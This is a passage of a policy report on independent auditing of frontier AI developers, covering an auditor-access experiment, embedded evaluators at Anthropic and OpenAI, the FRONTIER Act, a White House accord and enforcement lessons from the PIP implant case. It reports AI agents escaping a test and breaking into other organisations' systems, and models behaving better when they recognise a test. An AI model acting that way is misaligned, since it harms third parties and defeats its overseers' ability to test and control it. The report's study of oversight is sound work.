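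The auditors still had to trust Google to some extent, because they couldn't inspect all of the code and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. An enclave is also better suited to running a prewritten test than to an investigation, in which auditors choose each question based on earlier answers.

### An experiment on access, data and computing

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor without deep access to a model could compensate with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor in three tasks, and varied each probe's depth of access to the audited model, number of queries and size. If two combinations of these resources gave equally good results, an auditor could in principle substitute one for the other.

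| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to work out | The gap between two groups' average predictions | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | Whether a chatbot's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters |
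| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Access to the model's hidden layers, especially the early ones | The first hidden layer; more queries and a larger probe helped modestly |

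The fairness result is what statistics would predict. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, a gap of 12 percentage points. An auditor who tests 50 men and 50 women has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test could easily miss the gap. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 4 points. Seeing inside the tool would do little to make up for testing fewer applicants.

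Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. An auditor who sees only the reported answers has little to compare them with, but one who also sees the model's internal activations can detect that an answer belongs to a different input. For detecting lies, deeper access soon stopped helping. When the probes faced kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, more access sometimes didn't help, though larger probes still did. Auditors are closer to this situation in practice, because nobody can supply examples of every way a model might deceive.

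In these laboratory experiments, the small classifiers used synthetic data and the probes learned from examples with known answers. Another auditing method might do better with the same resources. The researchers didn't test the value of logs, documents or interviews, although their method could be extended to some of these. The study supports different access rules for different audits, but lawmakers can't derive a minimum number of queries from it. New York's bias auditors mainly needed more and better data about applicants, while an auditor in Illinois could cite the study to argue that a model's activations are among the materials "reasonably necessary" to check for manipulated test results.

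### From testing finished models to embedding

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Access widened in a pilot in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that it identifies.

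In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites, and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

METR conducted the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and its scope was narrow. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

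Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model used inside the company can do damage long before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

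In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

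### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto a report, as Boero also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

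OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

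Goodfire, the fourth, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't close to an audit, which needs a conclusion that someone outside the company can rely on.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
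|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
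| Can the evaluator describe the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affect the conclusions |
| A further limit | Anthropic's redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion | Findings from conversations with employees need confirmation | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves which Transluce employees take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

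The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. Embedding is attractive largely because outsiders can examine models before release, but the public will learn nothing about unreleased models from this pilot. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings, so the evaluators can at least warn the people who supervise the company.

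NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who criticised the narrow scope and the lack of access to employees' Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details, so Altman's September promise remains unfulfilled.

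### What the evaluators have published

Before METR had an office at Anthropic, it reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR (2026) had access to some unpublished material and found the evidence for this argument inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how employees used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own later tests.

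*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second example, from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR could compare the two only because it had access to the private version. It calculated 1.97 from one indicator there and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

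The first large report from the embedded team appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

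That estimate rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, which METR found to be rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It acknowledged that "twice as fast" is a judgement with wide margins.

Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

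On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

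Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors do, and they can punish an auditor whose evidence doesn't support the opinion. No public body has that role for METR. Anthropic's explanation is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from a public body that could read it in confidence.

OpenAI's pilots have just started. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and detection. Transluce's team was due to begin in early December, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI's narrower terms produce useful reports.

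### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the objection to judging these programmes by how much access the company gives. An evaluator can read thousands of documents and still have no good way to measure the risk. For example, access let METR see how weak the evidence from the staff survey was, but could not make it stronger. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, in comments quoted by EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

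Repeatability is the harder of the two for an embedded evaluator. An outsider can't repeat a test that uses an unreleased model, private data and a company's computers. A second evaluator with the same access could, so a company has a practical reason to admit more than one organisation and let them examine the same question. OpenAI has admitted four organisations but has mostly given them different questions.

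### Who may talk to an evaluator

Employees can explain what a company's documents leave out. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

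Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can report that OpenAI refused a request for confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it control over the facts that are hardest to prove without its confirmation.

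A dispute a few weeks earlier has made the rules more sensitive. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

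The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. If OpenAI is right, even safety specialists misjudged what they could tell an evaluator, so employees need clearer rules. If the researchers are right, employees also need protection when they follow those rules. Either way, cautious employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. The Illinois audit law doesn't mention interviews, so it does little to solve this problem.

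### Measured against the open letter

AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September sets five conditions for embedded evaluation, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly meets them all. The strictest is the same level of access as the company's own "highly privileged employees", including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to this than anything OpenAI has offered.

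OpenAI does better on the condition that companies embed several organisations with different expertise. It has also given Transluce a direct route to a board committee, as the letter asks. It is less clear that Goodfire meets the independence condition, which rules out other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an evaluator still has something to gain from pleasing a client that might make another offer.

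The letter is less helpful on redactions. It would allow them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only after a process with a time limit. Anthropic could argue that most of what it removed from METR's report was intellectual property. An exception this broad can let a company remove the most important evidence, and the letter doesn't specify who decides when an evaluator disputes a redaction.

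The remaining conditions are protection from retaliation and openness about methods and terms. The letter asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Apollo and Transluce have been fairly open about their terms, so outsiders could compare those terms with Altman's promise. Some signatories work for organisations that now evaluate these companies, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in wider access, but they also know better than most people what the work requires.

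Gyges doubts that any such arrangement can restrain Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few people and that its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR discloses these ties, but an accountant with comparable ones might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and the published findings don't resolve that problem.

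Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor over a critical report because the supervisor's authority comes from the state, whereas METR's comes from an agreement with Anthropic. Bauer-Kahan's bill would make the comparison more accurate by having California assign the evaluators, but legislators would still have to decide whom the evaluators may interview and what they may publish.

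## Voluntary audits and the dispute over federal law, June to December 2026

The federal government arranged its own access to AI models months before Anthropic and OpenAI opened their offices to evaluators. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let national security officials test their most advanced models before release. In July, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require outside audits nationwide and override state laws on the subject. In September, six companies promised the White House that they would voluntarily hire auditors.

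### Government testing before release

President Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for the order on 21 May because he disliked an earlier draft. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, describes the version he later signed in private as scaled back. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still sees the order as a change of direction, because Trump began his term by ending his predecessor's AI rules.

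Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its public release. According to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the selection of models. The plan followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in the world's software. The White House described the scheme as covering "cutting-edge cyber models" and denied that it was overseeing all new models. Officials have no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

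The order is public, but the framework for carrying it out is not. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release the framework. Without it, outsiders can't tell how officials test a model or what they expect a company to do about an alarming result.

Secrecy makes sense for the tests but is harder to defend for the rules on which models qualify, because publishing those rules would make unequal treatment easier to spot. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the scheme against companies it is fighting. Anthropic was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

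This testing is an evaluation rather than an audit. Officials check one model shortly before its release, mainly for one kind of danger. The public has no criteria to read and no conclusion to rely on. A 30-day test of a model also can't establish whether its developer kept its safety promises for the rest of the year. But the NSA knows things about attackers that no private auditor does, so it might find dangers that an audit would miss.

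### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Illinois exempts a laboratory that spends $3 billion on AI and earns $100 million a year, but the federal bill would cover it.

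| | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo it? | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who does it? | A competent outsider whom the developer hires | A licensed "independent verification organization" that the developer hires |
| What does it ask? | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards control catastrophic risk well enough |
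| By what method? | "Generally accepted" approaches that the bill doesn't name | A plan that the organisation writes and the government approves |
| How often? | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
| When does it start? | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence for an organisation that can take clients |

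The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including the rules on auditors' experience and financial ties and the developer's power to forbid notes and copies.

The bill would fix some of the Illinois law's weaknesses. It would expressly allow auditors to demand access to staff and systems. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer promise as little as the hypothetical Birch did. The Under Secretary would also receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions, including the audit report. But like the Illinois law, the bill doesn't name a standard for compliance auditors to follow.

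Verification is much more ambitious. The organisation must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 500. A verifier who estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 would pass the developer, while one who estimates it at 1 in 400 would fail it. Nobody can yet measure such a chance well enough to tell which verifier is right.

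The limit also loosens as a model becomes more valuable. With $200 billion in benefits, a chance of catastrophe just under 1 in 50 would be acceptable. This calculation requires putting a dollar value on human lives, but the bill provides no method for doing so. It also doesn't account for whether the people who would bear the risk are the ones who would benefit.

Each applicant for a verifier's licence would submit its own plan, with tests, metrics and a procedure for correcting faults, rather than follow a single method written by the government. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. An organisation whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. This is a promising compromise between a fixed standard and letting auditors choose freely, because verifiers could try different methods while an official checked each one.

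Licensing verifiers works only if adequate methods exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the audits and tests for severe risks in a federal blueprint from OpenAI depended on methods nobody has developed. If the same is true of verification, a conscientious Under Secretary would license no one. Very large developers would then never have to hire a verifier, because that duty begins only after the first licence is issued.

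The verifier sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether those fixes are enough. A developer that fails to hire a verifier or refuses it access can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, though regulations could require some fixes. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days.

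Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. That protection would help attract firms to dangerous work, but it would also remove a common reason for auditors to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive.

### What the bill would do to state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk, including requirements for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. New York's verifier bills and California's proposal for embedded evaluators would probably be unenforceable too.

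New York City could keep its bias audits, because they concern discrimination and the duty falls on employers that use a tool. California's register of auditors is a harder case, since it regulates auditors rather than developers. The word "new" might also cause litigation, because a state could argue that duties already in force are not new, although the sponsors clearly mean to displace them.

Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to meet the federal framework and audit duties. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not require the audits it has scheduled from January 2028, and developers would have until July 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal law. California and New York would also be unable to enforce safety frameworks before any federal framework was due. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption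 until the federal duties apply.

States would lose the power to write audit rules but could still help enforce the federal act. A state attorney general who opted in could receive many of the reports and could sue developers under the act unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violations.

### Support for the bill, and its progress

OpenAI supported parts of the bill at a meeting with lawmakers in September. This was the first time it had backed a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also backed California's two audit laws while asking Congress for national standards.

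LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the bill, H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. The bill had five listed sponsors from both parties. MLex reported on 10 September that it had not advanced.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, that would have the government test AI models itself. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before selling them. This would make the June order's voluntary testing mandatory, but it still wouldn't be an audit of the company.

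On 29 September one senator's objection blocked a Senate bill on mandatory safety reviews. This may have been the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but that is unconfirmed. The Senate can pass a bill without a vote only if no senator objects, so a single objection shows little about how many senators would support such reviews.

### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

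The accord has four commitments. Each company will set up "robust internal controls" and an internal team to monitor risks. It will work with an "independent external auditor", who will assess whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board will review the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already did some of this or had promised to.

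The design resembles the way a listed company oversees its accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of accounting rules, auditing standards or the PCAOB. The external auditor assesses controls that the company designed, and the accord doesn't specify how.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after that summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the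 risks.

### The December deadlines

In October Trump gave the accord's oversight to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the force's leaders as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. One of the force's first acts was to tell AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

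The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| What the company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
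| Say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditor to use. The board committee should meet by the day those standards are due, so its first meeting may have little compliance and no audit report to review. But an auditor hired early could point out vague standards before the company adopts them, if the company asks.

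The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The five commitments don't require a company to publish the report or send it to the government, and they set no penalty for a missed date or a bad result. A company could hire a firm that had never tested a model and still meet the December deadline.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a company hires the firm that helped design its controls to assess them. Desai would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms like Schellman, but the accord does leave these points out.

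The commitments don't specify who the auditor should be. Desai describes the accord as calling for "outside auditors or evaluators", so Anthropic could claim that METR already fills the role, and OpenAI could point to its four embedded assessors. A company could also use an accounting firm. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the start-up AIUC recently launched a joint service that combines an accountant's SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 certification and retests AI agents every quarter. These options would produce very different audits, but all of them might satisfy the accord.

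### One federal rule or several state ones

The accord doesn't displace state law, because only federal law can do that. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 whatever the six companies do voluntarily. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if that rule requires independent audits.

Supporters of a single federal rule want to avoid differing state regulations, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* calls a patchwork. Chris Lehane of OpenAI argues that Congress can set consistent standards for auditors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. BSA, a software trade group, told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of adding its own regime.

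The security argument is the most persuasive of these. The same few companies would undergo every state's audit, and each extra audit firm that sees a model's weights or a list of successful attacks is another target for thieves. The cost argument is weaker for now, because only Illinois requires these audits. A second state could also accept the Illinois report.

The argument for letting states regulate AI starts with Congress's inaction. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that states will act if the federal government doesn't. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and other states to follow California.

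States can also try different rules while nobody knows which ones work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Bogen and colleagues, Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls AI assessment an open technical and policy problem, with little agreement on the main risks. Illinois's law will test whether audits against a company's own framework reveal anything useful, and California's will test whether common standards and a register produce better auditors. If Congress preempted both laws in 2027, it would choose a national rule without those results.

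But a developer will probably run one safety programme for the whole country, so nobody could use these experiments to compare audited companies with unaudited ones. States would learn more about the audits themselves, including what the auditors found, what companies redacted and whether officials could use the reports. Congress could keep that benefit by setting federal minimum requirements and letting states demand more, or by making preemption expire after a few years. Letting states demand more would not give companies the single rule they want.

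### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Unless both houses pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Its support in both parties should help, but new committee leaders will decide whether it gets a hearing. Democrats from California, New York and Illinois may be reluctant to displace laws their own states have just passed.

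The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Even if no audit law passes, a committee could subpoena the unpublished testing framework or a company's first audit report under the accord.

Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Preemption of state laws might persuade him to accept an audit mandate, since his administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. Democrats would then have to decide how much state power to give up for a federal audit mandate.

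## What enforcers can do without an agreed procedure

An audit law can fail even if every company hires an auditor on time. The enforcer may be unable to prove that a poor audit broke the law, which makes it safer for a company to pick a lenient auditor. A company facing a fine can argue that the law never told it what to do, and can present a favourable report as proof of good faith. Older audit regimes provide evidence of the first two problems, but the last two are still supported mostly by argument.

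### One developer under three laws

Suppose an AI company called Cedar has $2 billion in yearly revenue and trains a frontier model. In 2028 it launches a tool, built on the model, that ranks job applicants. Cedar sells the tool in Europe and uses it to hire for its own New York office. Four things go wrong that year:

1. In New York, the tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70.
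2. Cedar's framework promises that two outside teams will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, but only one team tests this model.
3. Cedar announces that both teams tested it.
4. During a separate test, an AI agent escapes and copies files from another company's server, without injuring anyone.

| | New York City | EU | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of 0.70 | The auditor calculates it and Cedar posts it; the audit law sets no penalty for a low ratio | Cedar assesses its own tool and need not publish a ratio | Outside the audit |
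| Missing test team | Outside the audit | Perhaps no breach, since one qualified team may satisfy the Code of Practice | A deviation in the redacted report, if the auditor finds it material; fine of up to $1 million |
| False announcement | Outside the audit | Fine of up to $60 million if Cedar repeats the claim in reply to a formal request | Also a matter for the auditor; fine of up to $3 million as a second violation |
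| Escaped agent | Outside the audit | Cedar may have to report it, but lawyers disagree about tests | Probably not reportable, because nobody was hurt |

No single auditor would examine all four problems. Cedar's chatbot has too few European users to need a yearly audit under the Digital Services Act, so in the EU the company mostly checks itself. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, for misleading the Commission, and officials could impose it without an audit. In Illinois the two fines total at most $4 million, or 0.2% of Cedar's revenue.

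One report couldn't satisfy all three laws, but one firm could do much of the work for all three. New York requires that the firm had no part in building the hiring tool, and Illinois requires that it has employed or hired experts in frontier AI safety. The firm could collect the applicants' results, model versions and test logs once, then write separate reports. Cedar would still have to sign its own EU declaration for the hiring tool, but it could send the firm's model tests to the AI Office if the firm qualified as an external evaluator.

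Illinois makes this harder in two ways. Cedar may forbid the auditor to keep copies, so the firm might have to gather the same evidence again for another regulator. Illinois also accepts only federal laws, regulations or guidance as a substitute for its own requirements, so an audit done for New York City or the EU doesn't count.

### Proving that an audit was inadequate

Suppose Cedar's Illinois auditor never asks for the test records and reports no deviations. If an employee later reveals that the second team did no testing, the attorney general can fine Cedar for breaking its framework. Fining Cedar for the poor audit is harder, because the act names no auditing standard. It would be easier if the report left out something the act requires, such as a description of the audit's methods, because the state can penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document".

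Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so this difficulty is still a prediction for AI, but it has already arisen with medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and approved PIP each time without ever examining an implant. By the time French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV.

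One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law required of TÜV. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps once evidence suggests that a product may break the rules. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

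National courts then disagreed about what TÜV should have noticed. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing in her case showed that TÜV knew or should have known of the fraud. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), held that an obvious anomaly in PIP's purchases called for a surprise visit. PIP had made about 20,000 implants in 2004 without buying any of the approved gel that year, and TÜV's auditors acknowledged having checked the purchasing department's accounts.

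The French judges had more evidence, because criminal investigators had questioned the auditors. In Schmitt's case, the courts worked from an account in which TÜV had never audited PIP's business records. But even French courts disagreed about when TÜV should have acted. One appeal court blamed TÜV for PIP's certification from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the gap in PIP's purchases should have come to light at an audit in November 2004. Another held that TÜV's duty to make surprise visits began in September 2006. The Cour de cassation (2023) rejected both dates in separate rulings on the same day. It rejected the later date because the gap was visible by 2004. The dates matter because a woman who received her implants before TÜV had any reason to be suspicious will find it harder to blame TÜV.

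TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that the court overturned all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the dispute to another court in Lyon. It adds that criminal courts had found TÜV to be a victim of the fraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that the rulings definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. Both accounts can be true, because a court can find that TÜV breached its duty and still leave open who should receive compensation. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two French rulings from 2024 that again held the certifier could be liable.

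The rules let TÜV decide when to investigate further, so judges had to work out afterwards what an adequate audit would have been, which took more than a decade. But an agreed procedure might not have protected the patients, because a procedure that is too weak mainly gives a careless auditor a defence. TÜV argued in court that professional standards required only periodic audits and sample checks unless it had signs of a fault.

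### Choosing a lenient auditor

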